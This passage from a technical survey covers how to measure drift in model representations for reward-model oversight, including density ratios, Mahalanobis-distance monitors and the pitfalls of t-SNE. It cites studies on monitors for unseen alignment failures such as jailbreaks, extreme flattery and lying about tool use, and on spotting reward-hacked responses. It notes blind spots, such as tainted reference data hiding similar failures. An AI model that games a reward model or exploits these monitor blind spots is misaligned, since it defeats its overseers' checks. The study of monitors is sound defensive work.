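The same argument applies to typicality. In the uniform coordinates every sample has exactly the average log density, so every sample passes a typicality test. A density ratio doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in a review for particle physicists, published in *Machine Learning*, that the ratio is also the best possible score. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score detects more of the new data at the same false alarm rate. The lab can estimate the ratio without estimating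 either density. If a well-fitted classifier, trained on equal numbers of old and new texts, gives a text a probability $c$ of being new, the ratio of the new density to the old is $c/(1-c)$.

A ratio, however, requires a second distribution. When measuring drift, the lab has one, since it can sample as many summaries from the new model as it likes. To catch a failure that nobody has seen yet, it has to guess the second distribution. Järve and colleagues make the guess explicit by proving that low density is the optimal score if the unfamiliar data are spread uniformly over the space. They suspect that some change of coordinates always makes the unfamiliar data uniform, but have not proved it, and finding the right change would require knowing what those data look like. Choosing a better representation or a background model therefore requires an assumption about future failures. Le Lan and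 Dinh ask mainly that people state such assumptions openly.

### Results on language model activations

In a blog post, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes testing a detector on a task where the right answers were known. The group fine-tuned the language model Mistral 7B on sets of questions so that it answered correctly when the prompt contained one kind of name and followed a faulty rule when it contained another. The group trained the detector only on activations from easy questions in the reliable mode, then tested whether it could flag the faulty mode on hard questions with names the detector had not seen.

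Plain Mahalanobis distance had the best average AUROC of the detectors that judge one text at a time, at 0.87. The local outlier factor reached 0.85, and Mahalanobis distance along only the top directions reached 0.80, which suggests that the low-variance directions helped here. On seven of the ten question sets, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.988, so its average on the other three must have been just under 0.6. In one of those three, over 95% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 95% of the hard ones had the answer "false", a shift that would make the reliable mode look unusual too.

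Scoring a whole batch of test activations together raised the average to 0.94. The method whitens the batch with the covariance of the trusted data, then gives extra weight to the direction that still varies most. A lab could use this approach if it collects the new model's responses before judging them, though it works better for a single recurring fault than for many different rare ones.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mahalanobis distance could catch failures that a monitor had not learned to recognize. The researchers trained a monitor on safe and unsafe conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure, such as extreme flattery and lying about using software tools. They fitted a Gaussian to the monitor's final-layer activations on safe conversations and added a weighted Mahalanobis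 distance to the monitor's own score. They set the cutoff to allow false alarms on 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

With the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, adding the distance raised the average share of failures caught from 38.8% to 44.8%. The share rose from 46.3% to 64.7% for jailbreaks, but only from 0% to 1.8% for insecure code. Feng and colleagues found that in a larger model, the activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. The distance helped least with failures that fell along the same line. Training had apparently removed unneeded distinctions from the monitor's activations, and a density model fitted to those activations cannot recover them.

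The distance also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, none of which the monitor alone had flagged. Adding perplexity to the monitor's score instead of the distance caught nearly as many failures, 43.1%, and flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili examples to the data used to fit the Gaussian, the distance's false alarms fell to 7.6% and it still caught 44.8% of failures. Known false alarms are therefore easy to correct, but the result also suggests that a few bad examples left in the reference data could hide others like them. Researchers who use the same distance to look for reward hacking also need a clean reference set.

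## t-SNE plots

Cosine similarity, MMD and density estimates all summarize vectors as numbers. Researchers often add a scatter plot with one dot per text and different colors for the labeled set and the new model's summaries. The most popular way to reduce thousands of coordinates to two is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding). In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) designed it to keep close neighbors together, even when this distorts larger distances.

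### From neighbors to dots

The algorithm first computes, for each text $i$, the probability of picking each other text $j$ as its neighbor:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The algorithm adjusts each text's width $\sigma_i$ until the text's neighbor probabilities have a chosen perplexity. Perplexity is $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities, and it equals $k$ if $k$ neighbors are equally likely and the rest have probability zero. At a perplexity of 30, every text has about 30 effective neighbors, whether it lies in a crowded region or a sparse one. Typical values are 5 to 50.

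The algorithm then averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of texts. For dots at positions $y_i$ in the plane, it uses a different similarity, based on Student's t-distribution:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\text{sum of } w \text{ over all pairs}}.$$

The similarity between dots in the plane has heavy tails, so it falls slowly with distance. Before normalization, two texts $3\sigma$ apart have a Gaussian similarity of 0.011, and their dots must be 9.4 units apart to match it. For texts $1\sigma$ apart, the matching distance is only 0.8. This stretching makes room for moderately distant texts, since a plane has much less space than the original vector space. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from each other, compared with only three in a plane.

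Finally, the algorithm moves the dots to minimize the KL divergence between the two sets of similarities, $\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. Placing close neighbors far apart increases this divergence much more than placing distant texts close together. The dots start at random positions near the center and move by gradient descent. In the first steps, the algorithm multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant, originally 4 and now usually 12. This early exaggeration pulls neighbors into tight clumps that can still move past one another.

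t-SNE's gradient descent can end in many different arrangements of the points, so two random starts can give two different plots. For data with a circular symmetry, *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (Haridas and Murray, 2026) constructs infinitely many arrangements at which the descent would stop, some with clusters that the data don't have. The proof depends on two conjectures.

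### How people read the plots

A reader will probably conclude that the new model has drifted far if the two colors form separate clusters, and hardly at all if they mix. A small, tight cluster suggests a loss of diversity, and stray dots suggest strange responses. Researchers who study reward hacking read such plots this way. For example, *InfoRM* (2024) and *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) treat outlying dots as likely hacked responses.

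The width of a gap and the size of an island are unreliable measures of distance and spread in representation space. Suppose the new summaries are already so far from the labeled ones that no text has an effective neighbor in the other set. If they move ten times as far away, the probabilities between the sets stay close to zero and the plot hardly changes. If their spread then halves, every $\sigma_i$ among them halves too, so the probabilities stay the same and the island is as large as before. A t-SNE plot can therefore completely hide the loss of diversity that often follows reinforcement learning.

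Mixed colors can be just as misleading. Suppose an old model and a new model summarize the same 1,000 posts on very different subjects, and the embedding of each new summary differs from that of the old summary of the same post by the same fixed vector. If that vector is much shorter than the distances between posts, each new summary's nearest neighbor is the old summary of the same post. The colors can then mix throughout the plot, even though comparing the two means would easily detect the shift.

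### The same plot from different data

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a t-SNE plot reveals little about how well separated two clusters are. Adding a constant $C$ to the squared distance between every pair of texts multiplies the numerator of the neighbor probability $p_{j|i}$, and each term in its denominator, by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. The factor cancels, so the probabilities and the possible plots stay the same.

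For example, suppose the squared distance is 1 between texts in the same cluster and 3 between texts in different clusters, so the distances are 1 and 1.73 and the clusters are clearly separated. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes the distances 10.05 and 10.15, which differ by only 1%. Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score, which for each text is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the average distance to its own cluster and $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. In this example, the addition lowers the average score from 0.42 to 0.01, but at any given perplexity t-SNE can produce exactly the same set of final plots as before.

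They prove that any clustered data set has such "impostors", with silhouette scores arbitrarily close to zero. They also built one from real measurements of 2,638 blood cells. The plots of the real data and the impostor were nearly indistinguishable, although the distances in the impostor were almost all equal. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbors as before. The plot therefore correctly shows which cells are near each other, but doesn't show how much nearer they are than the other cells.

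Many labs first use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce their vectors to the few dozen directions of greatest variance. The cancellation is then no longer exact, but Bergam and colleagues still found data sets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores after this step.

Nearly identical data can also give completely different plots. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the distances by about 1% at most, and got strikingly different plots. They also prove that arbitrarily small changes are enough to turn any possible t-SNE plot into any other. They chose the changes deliberately, so a language model is unlikely to produce a particular false plot by accident. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, and small differences then have a large effect on the plot.

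### One added point

A single extra point can also destroy visible clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the two clusters clearly. They then added one point at the mean of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. The same happened with 5,000 points.

As in the earlier nearest-neighbor example, typical points in many dimensions are closer to the center than to each other. If the clusters are fairly close together, a point at the overall mean is therefore the nearest neighbor of almost every other point. It takes up much of their neighbor probability, which weakens the attraction within each cluster, especially at low perplexity. Bergam and colleagues prove that, at a perplexity of 1, adding one point can make a clustered data set and one with no clusters have exactly the same possible plots.

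A lab could easily make this mistake by including the mean vector of the labeled set in the fit to mark the center of the plot. A bland summary whose vector is close to the mean might have a milder effect.

### Outliers inside the main cloud

Bergam and colleagues also prove a limit on how far t-SNE can draw one dot from all the others. They measure how extreme a dot is by dividing the width of the widest empty strip between it and the rest by the largest distance between any two of the rest (or by 1, if that distance is smaller). In a final t-SNE plot of a large sample, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 regardless of the data, even for a summary that was 1,000 times as far from the cloud in the original data as the cloud is wide.

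The neighbor probabilities limit how far out an outlier's dot can be. Even an extreme outlier's probabilities $p_{j|i}$ sum to 1, so after averaging, its total attraction to the other texts is at least $1/(2n)$. If the dot is too far out, this attraction exceeds the repulsion and gradient descent moves it back. Van der Maaten and Hinton wanted this minimum because without it, an outlier's position would hardly affect the cost and could be almost anywhere.

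The ratio rarely exceeded 0.2 in their experiments, and the plots placed some outliers among the other points. One test used 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, with 30 coordinates each. Every fraudulent record met their definition of an outlier in the original space. The t-SNE plot mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while a plot of the first two principal components kept most of the fraudulent ones separate.

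The results were similar for text. Bergam and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to represent 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics as vectors with 1,024 coordinates. Adding 1,100 far outliers did not noticeably harm the topic clusters in the t-SNE plot, but adding only 220 points between the clusters could halve the plot's silhouette score. They made each of these 220 points artificially, by averaging a cluster center with the vectors of ten random articles.

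A t-SNE plot may place the most extreme responses inside the main cloud of points, so looking for stray dots is a poor way to find reward hacking. A lab should search for outliers in the original representation space instead.

### PCA and UMAP

PCA shows outliers better than t-SNE because it is a linear projection and roughly preserves large distances, but it often hides clusters in text. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich et al., 2025) gives an example with 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. The first two principal components explained only 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA plot showed little visible structure. The t-SNE plot had many clusters with recognizable topics, such as video games and mathematics.

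UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is the main alternative to t-SNE. It also keeps neighbors together, and *UMAP* (2018) reports that it is faster. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP pulls neighbors together more strongly than t-SNE, which makes clusters tighter and the gaps between them clearer. Switching from t-SNE to UMAP can therefore make the same drift look larger.

Bergam and colleagues repeated their main tests with UMAP. The blood cells and their impostor again produced similar clusters, though in different positions, and small changes to equally spaced points again produced very different plots. Adding a single point distorted the clusters less than it did with t-SNE, but adding several could still distort them. UMAP also hid outliers, often deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE tended to put them at the edges.

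*A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) finds that t-SNE generally preserves neighborhoods better than UMAP. But on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online forum posts, t-SNE's accuracy fell more sharply than UMAP's as the researchers perturbed the data, so neither method is clearly safer for measuring drift.

### When t-SNE recovers clusters

Some of the support for t-SNE comes from proofs. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) shows that early exaggeration shrinks each well-separated cluster to a small ball. This alone does not rule out overlap between clusters. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) proves that roughly spherical, well-separated clusters also stay apart with high probability.

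Their result requires the means of Gaussian clusters with variance one in each of $d$ dimensions to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, while a typical point is $d^{1/2}$ from its own mean. With 4,096 coordinates, these distances are 8 and 64. A gap in the plot can therefore come from a shift that is small compared with the spread of the data. The gap still reflects a real difference, since a linear classifier given the direction of a shift of 8 would mislabel only about 3 texts in 100,000.

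Because t-SNE ignores constants added to all squared distances, it can also filter out much of the independent noise in high-dimensional data. Such noise, spread over many coordinates, raises all squared distances by about the same amount. Bergam and colleagues used t-SNE to plot two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and the plots hardly changed as the number of dimensions grew, even though the distances became almost equal.

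The proofs cover only the early exaggeration phase, and most use a much larger exaggeration constant than the usual 12. In simulations in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026), the plot looked quite different by the end of the run. Li and Mossel also prove that, for many random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the arrangement that minimizes t-SNE's objective puts nearly all the dots in one tiny ball. Such points are almost equally far apart, and the similarities between pairs of dots in a plane are closest to equal when the dots are in nearly the same place. Their proof uses one fixed kernel width for all points instead of setting each point's width by perplexity.

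The other gap is that real data rarely meet the conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked them on several data sets and found violations in every one, including the handwritten digits that Linderman and Steinerberger used as an example. t-SNE is known to work well on some of these data sets, so a violation does not mean that the plot will be bad. But the paper also presents five data sets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show. One contained 58,000 records in three large classes and four small ones, and its plot looked like a single diamond made of many small groups.

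For the three smallest of these data sets, trying perplexities from 10 to 150 and better optimization methods did not reveal the clusters. A different algorithm did show them, but its plots had a higher t-SNE cost than the plots that hid them. The problem was therefore the cost function, and choosing the run with the lowest cost would not have helped.

Random starts can make t-SNE distort even very simple data. Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE with default settings on points along a straight line, and the algorithm produced a tangle it could not undo. Summaries from successive checkpoints of a training run might form a similar line, so t-SNE could make gradual drift look like a series of jumps.

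### Finding texts to read

De Bodt and 20 colleagues, including a developer of UMAP, defend two-dimensional plots as a tool for exploration. They quote the statistician John Tukey, who called the picture-examining eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". Such plots revealed clusters of retracted papers in their own work, and they cite other cases where plots exposed wrong labels and duplicated samples. They advise against using a plot as evidence for a definite conclusion.

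Exploring a t-SNE plot could be very useful to a lab studying drift. If a small cluster contains only the new model's summaries, someone can read 20 of them and may find that they all open with the same phrase or repeat a sentence. An average cosine or an MMD would not immediately identify those texts. For this use, the plot only has to put similar texts together, which t-SNE often does well. In one test by van der Maaten and Hinton, a nearest-neighbor classifier of handwritten digits had an error rate of 5.13% using only positions in the plot, compared with 5.75% using all 784 pixels.

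*On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that t-SNE can create clusters that are not in the data. But t-SNE doesn't use the colors when it places the dots, so if both samples came from the same source, a false island would usually contain both colors. An island of one color is therefore better evidence that the samples differ than the presence of an island alone, though it isn't evidence that they differ by much.

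### Checks for a usable plot

The lab should fit both samples together, with equal numbers of texts from each. Standard t-SNE computes positions only for the texts it is given and doesn't learn a rule for placing new ones, so coordinates from separate fits can't be compared. To follow drift over several checkpoints, the lab should include the outputs from all of them in one fit.

The lab should then repeat the fit at several perplexities, such as 10, 30 and 100, with several random seeds for each, and show all the results. Picking the plot with the clearest gap would favor whatever the lab expected to find. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) finds that clusters change from run to run on some data sets, while on others the plots are very stable even when they overfit noise, so agreement between seeds is a weak check.

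A self-split control helps detect islands that appear without drift. The lab plots two random halves of the labeled set in different colors, with the same sample size and settings. The two colors should mix. If the plot still has islands, then islands can appear without any drift, and the lab should look only for differences in how the colors are distributed.

Drawing the dots in random order prevents one color from covering the other. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend removing the axis tick marks, because tick marks imply that readers can measure the distances.

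Any claim about drift needs a number computed from the original vectors. The closest match to what t-SNE shows is the share of each text's ten nearest neighbors that come from the same model. With samples of equal size and no shift, this share is about one half. It is somewhat lower if both models answered the same prompts, because the most similar text is often the other model's answer to the same prompt. The self-split should therefore provide the baseline. If the plot has a wide gap but the share is close to the baseline, the gap is probably an artifact. The lab can report the MMD to measure the size of the drift, and sort responses by Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbor distance to find extreme ones.

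If the texts in an island suggest a specific change, such as a new opening phrase, the lab can count how often it occurs in fresh samples from both models.

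## How each measure changes with the geometry of the space

Other measures besides cosine similarity also depend on a network's partly arbitrary coordinates. If the lab multiplies every vector $h$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and replaces the reward model's weights $w$ with $A^{-\top}w$, all the scores stay the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes this exchange for linear probes. A similar result applies to the model that writes the summaries. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that if two sets of final-layer vectors and output weights give identical token probabilities, and the vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one set of vectors into the other.

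A network's outputs therefore don't determine the distances between its vectors. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* shows this by inserting such a map into two small image classifiers and compensating for it in the next layer. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of images changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both, an image typically kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbors. A map that stretched the space more would have produced larger changes, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't estimate its typical size.

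### Five changes of coordinates

The table below assumes that the lab applies the same change to the labeled and new vectors, then recomputes every mean, covariance and density. "Scales" means that doubling all coordinates doubles the distance. The columns follow the scheme that *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses for measures that compare two networks.

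| Measure | Rotation | Translation | Uniform scaling | General linear map | Nonlinear invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between means | same | changes | same | changes | changes |
| Euclidean distance between means | same | same | scales | changes | changes |
| Fréchet and Wasserstein distances (unsquared) | same | same | scales | changes | changes |
| Gaussian MMD, fixed width | same | same | changes | changes | changes |
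| Gaussian MMD, width set from the data | same | same | same | changes | changes |
| Nearest neighbors, t-SNE | same | same | same | changes | changes |
| Mahalanobis distance | same | same | same | same | changes |
| Order of texts by density | same | same | same | same | changes |
| Density ratio, KL divergence | same | same | same | same | same |

Rotation and translation preserve the distance between any two vectors, so they don't change any measure computed from those distances. Cosine similarity depends on angles measured from the origin, so translating the vectors, for example by centering them, can change it.

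Uniform scaling changes all distances by the same factor. A Gaussian kernel then gives pairs of texts a lower or higher similarity, unless its width is scaled too. Kornblith and colleagues scale the width with the distances by setting it to a fraction of the median distance. A lab that keeps the width fixed over a training run therefore has to reset it when it switches to a different encoder.

A general linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. Mahalanobis distance survives because the covariance changes along with the vectors. After the map, the mean is $A\mu$ and the covariance is $A\Sigma A^\top$, so

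$$(Ax-A\mu)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Ax-A\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Mahalanobis distances stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates only if they are computed with the full covariance. Shrinking the covariance toward the identity matrix breaks this invariance, and so does keeping only the directions of greatest variance. If only the diagonal of the covariance is used, even a rotation can change the distances. A lab with fewer texts than coordinates has to use one of these approximations, so in practice its Mahalanobis distances will depend on the coordinates.

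For densities, the effect of an invertible map $f$ follows from the same volume correction that normalizing flows use:

$$p_{\text{after}}(f(x)) = \frac{p_{\text{before}}(x)}{\left|\det \partial f/\partial x\right|}.$$

A linear map stretches volumes equally everywhere, so it changes every density by the same factor and preserves the ranking of the texts by density. A nonlinear map can stretch some regions more than others and so change the ranking. For example, suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, which is 1.8 at $x = 0.9$ and 0.6 at $x = 0.3$. In the coordinate $x^2$, the density is 1 everywhere. In the coordinate $x^4$, it is about 0.6 at $x = 0.9$ and 5.6 at $x = 0.3$, so the ranking is reversed.

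Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a map can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Forcing the labeled vectors to follow a standard Gaussian, as a normalizing flow does, therefore doesn't determine which texts count as unusual.

Density ratios and KL divergence stay the same because the determinant cancels.

The last column applies when a lab switches from one causal language model to another as its encoder. Kornhardt and colleagues cite a proof that such a model almost surely gives different texts different last-token vectors, so the switch is a nonlinear invertible map on the texts. Only the bottom row of the table is unchanged by such a map. The lab still has to estimate the ratio in that row from samples, which may be much easier in one space than in another.

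### Two shifts whose order reverses

Suppose the labeled vectors have two independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The vectors for one new model's summaries are shifted by (5, 0) and those for another's by (0, 0.5), with no change in spread. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. The MMD rows use the median distance between labeled vectors as the kernel width.

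| Measure | Shift of (5, 0) | Shift of (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between means | 5 | 0.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance between means | 0.5 | 5 |
| Squared MMD, original coordinates | 0.047 | 0.0015 |
| Squared MMD, after whitening | 0.030 | 1.08 |
| KL divergence | 0.125 | 12.5 |
| Error of the best classifier | 40% | 0.6% |

The first shift is ten times as large as the second by Euclidean distance, but a tenth as large by Mahalanobis distance. Which shift has the larger MMD depends on the coordinates the lab uses, even though the median rule sets the kernel width both times. The measures in the last two rows don't depend on the coordinates, and like Mahalanobis distance, they show that the second shift is far easier to detect. Euclidean distance measures how far the summaries moved in the network's own units, which still matters if the network's later layers respond more to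 large movements than to small ones.

A lab might also ask whether the drift points in the direction that raises the reward model's score. Let this direction be $w = (1, 1)$. The two shifts then raise the average score by 5 and 0.5, and whitening doesn't alter these increases because $w$ changes in the opposite way to the vectors. The cosine between $w$ and the shift does change, from 0.71 for both shifts in the original coordinates to 1.00 and 0.01 after whitening. The change in average score is therefore safer to report, although weighting the cosine by the covariance also removes its dependence on the coordinates.

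### Full invariance has a cost

In work on comparing networks, Raghu and colleagues argued that a good measure should ignore all linear maps, because a following linear layer could undo any such map. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes the dispute that followed.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that when the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are examples, a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation of full rank. The same problem arises when measuring drift. For example, 1,000 labeled summaries and 1,000 new ones, with 4,096 coordinates each, give 2,000 vectors that are normally linearly independent. An invertible linear map can turn these into any other 2,000 independent vectors, so a fully invariant measure would return the same number for a huge shift and for no shift. Shrinkage and projection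 avoid this problem only because they give up full invariance.

Their other objection is that linear maps affect training. In linear models, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random starts also end up with similar directions of greatest variance. The variance along a direction therefore partly reflects what the network learned, and dividing it out discards that information. This is a good reason to report a Euclidean or MMD distance alongside a Mahalanobis one, particularly when they disagree.

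### Whose vectors to use

The lab has three obvious choices of encoder, which respond to different things. One is the new model itself, whose activations reflect the information it needs to predict the next token, including small details of wording. But the model changes with every training step, so its vector for any fixed text changes too.

The reward model's final layer reflects every change that can affect the score. But training can remove distinctions that a judge doesn't need, as it apparently did in the monitor that Feng and colleagues tested. Two summaries that differ only in a flaw the judge hasn't learned to detect may have almost the same vector.

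An outside text encoder is independent of both models, and different labs can use the same one. Many were trained with vectors of length one, which removes the arbitrary stretching that Bouhsine discusses. However, embedding models can fail to detect damage to the text. Besides the weak response to shuffled words, Kornhardt and colleagues found that more damage can even reduce the measured distance in NeoBERT, a recent text encoder. They inserted a meaningless marker at random places between words, and when they raised the insertion rate from 20% to 50%, the distance from real text fell by 6%.

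### Text drift and encoder drift

If the lab encodes each checkpoint's summaries with that checkpoint's own activations, it mixes up two changes. Let $h_0$ be the encoder at the start and $h_t$ the encoder after $t$ steps. The change in the mean vector splits into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[h_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[h_0] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[h_0] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[h_0]}_{\text{drift of the text}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[h_t - h_0]}_{\text{drift of the encoder}}.$$

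The second term can be large even if the new model writes exactly what the old one did. With a frozen encoder, $h_t = h_0$ and only the first term remains. The frozen encoder can be a saved copy of the starting model, which preserves that model's sensitivity to wording. The same problem arises if the lab retrains its reward model. The lab should then re-encode the labeled set with the new version instead of comparing new vectors with stored ones.

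To measure the encoder's drift alone, the lab can hold the texts fixed and encode them with both versions. Kornblith and colleagues propose centered kernel alignment (CKA) for such comparisons. For each version, CKA centers the vectors and computes the dot product between every pair of texts, then measures how well the two tables of dot products agree. The result is 1 if the two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and a uniform scaling. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different data sets had similar early layers but not similar later ones. If fine-tuning has the same effect, the encoder will drift most in its late layers, including the one from which a reward model computes its score.

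### When the encoder changes the answer

Liu and Han used frozen encoders to track their eight retrained models. In some experiments, one model generated most of the shared pool, and they compared the result with that of a pool to which every model contributed equally. They ran each comparison with two random seeds. The table gives the distance between the two outcomes divided by the distance between two equal-share runs that differed only in seed.

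| Largest writer and its share | DeBERTa-v3 | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 90% | 31.0 and 28.8 | 16.6 and 15.0 |
| Phi-2, 50% | 5.0 and 6.9 | 2.2 and 2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 50% | 4.5 and 3.4 | 1.5 and 1.6 |
| SmolLM2, 50% | 1.9 and 4.9 | 0.8 and 1.0 |
| Phi-2, 28% | 1.4 and 2.9 | 0.8 and 1.1 |

The largest shift is much larger than the rest with both encoders, but whether the smallest shifts can be distinguished from noise depends on the encoder. In the second run, the shift for SmolLM2's pool was 4.9 times the noise level with one encoder and no different from noise with the other. The order of the SmolLM2 and Qwen3 pools also differed between encoders in that run.

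Raw distances alone don't show how sensitive an encoder is to drift, because the noise also differs between encoders. Over five generations of equal shares, the models drifted by 0.083 with DeBERTa-v3 and by 0.29 with all-mpnet-base-v2, about 3.5 times as far. But the noise was about eight times as large with all-mpnet-base-v2, so it was the less sensitive encoder despite giving larger distances.

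Liu and Han also checked their results without an encoder, by counting common function words. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the drift lagged the equal-share run by 2.5 to 3 generations with both encoders. With word counts it lagged by only 0.7 to 1.2 generations, and two equal-share runs already differed by 0.65. The direction holds up, but the size of the delay depends a lot on the measure.

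Kornhardt and colleagues varied more of these choices. They sampled text from GPT-2-large at five temperatures (higher temperatures make the choice of words more random) and measured how far each sample was from real web text. With GPT-2-large or Dream-7B as the encoder, the sample at temperature 1.0 was closest. With Qwen3-0.6B or OLMo-2-1B, the closest was at the neighboring setting, 0.9. Changing how they fed the text to OLMo had a larger effect. When they gave OLMo each text twice in a row and kept only the second copy's vectors, the best temperature rose to 1.3, the highest they tried. Adding a separator between the copies brought it back to 0.9.

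The distance also depends on where in the text a change occurs. With vectors from all of OLMo's tokens, shuffling a fifth of the tokens in the first 5% of each text raised the distance from 0.87 to 2.05, while the same damage in the last 5% raised it only to 0.91. An edit affects the vectors of all later tokens, so an early edit affects more of them. Last-token pooling is instead more sensitive to changes near the end. With GPT-2-large, replacing ten tokens at the start of each text raised the distance from 0.97 to 2.55, and replacing ten at the end raised it to 23.92. Dream-7B, in which every token's vector depends on the whole text, responded about equally to damage at both ends.

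These choices can change which of two systems looks better. Measured with GPT-2-large and OLMo vectors, the diffusion language model LDDM-U was closer to real text than a conventional model was, but with Dream vectors it was further away (24.2, against 22.2 for the conventional model). A lab should therefore choose its encoder and pooling before it sees the results, and repeat the comparison with a second encoder. The effect of layer choice is less clear, because these tests all used final-layer vectors.

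### Distances inside a reward model

The standard training loss for reward models depends on distances in the model's own space. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, derive this from the Bradley–Terry loss. For a preferred response with vector $h_w$, a rejected one with vector $h_l$, and a score difference $d = r_w - r_l$, the size of the update to the scoring layer is

$$\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\|h_w - h_l\|.$$

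The size of the update to the reward model's final layer is the prediction error times the distance between the two responses in representation space. For the rest of the network, this product times a constant is an upper bound on the update if the network is smooth enough. A pair that the model ranks wrongly, with a reward difference of $d = -1$ and a distance of 1, produces a final-layer update of size 0.73. A pair that it ranks correctly, with $d = 2$ and a distance of 10, produces a larger update, of size 1.19.

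Xie and colleagues confirmed the pattern on real preference data, where updates grew with distance among pairs with nearly the same prediction error. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the two responses were closest together in the reasoning pairs, which also produced the smallest updates. Many of these pairs were programs that differed by a single mistake.

To correct this, they multiplied each pair's loss by the current average distance divided by the pair's own distance. Over five random seeds, this raised accuracy on reasoning pairs from 65.3% to 70.5% and changed accuracy in the other categories by about half a point or less. When they replaced the distance between last-token vectors with cosine distance or with a distance between mean-pooled vectors, average accuracy fell slightly below that of the ordinary loss. This makes sense because the scoring layer uses the last-token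 vector directly, including its length.

The result also supports the view that a network's coordinates matter for training. If two pairs have the same prediction error, but the representations differ by (5, 0) in the first pair and (0, 0.5) in the second, the first pair produces an update to the scoring layer ten times as large as the second's. In whitened coordinates, the second pair's update would be ten times as large as the first's, even though the reward model assigns identical scores in both coordinate systems.

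A small distance in a reward model's space is therefore weak evidence that a new model has not drifted. Responses with a subtle but decisive error can lie close to correct ones, and the standard loss does little to correct the reward model in those cases. If the new model's summaries drift toward small factual mistakes, the measured distance could stay low because the reward model was trained least effectively on such errors. This is an inference from how the loss works, since Xie and colleagues did not measure the drift of a policy.

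In one study, the average distance between preferred and rejected responses shifted considerably while the reward model trained. A distance of 5 can therefore be large at one checkpoint and small at another. Dividing by the average distance between preferred and rejected labeled responses at the same checkpoint corrects for a uniform change of scale, but not for changes in the relative scale of different directions.

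## Why a large distance need not mean a large error

The distance, whether small or large, is weak evidence of whether a judge still works. The new model's summaries may lie far from the labeled set while the reward model ranks them as accurately as before. A shift is harmful if it raises the judge's error and benign otherwise. The measures in the previous sections depend only on the two sets of vectors, but whether a shift is harmful also depends on where the judge makes its mistakes.

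### The change in error

Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the judge is wrong about a text $x$, and let $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the densities of the labeled texts and the new model's texts. For a reward model, $x$ is a pair of responses to one prompt, and an error is a preference for the worse response. If $e$ stays the same,

$$\text{change in error} = \int e(x)\,\big(p_{\text{new}}(x) - p_{\text{old}}(x)\big)\,dx.$$

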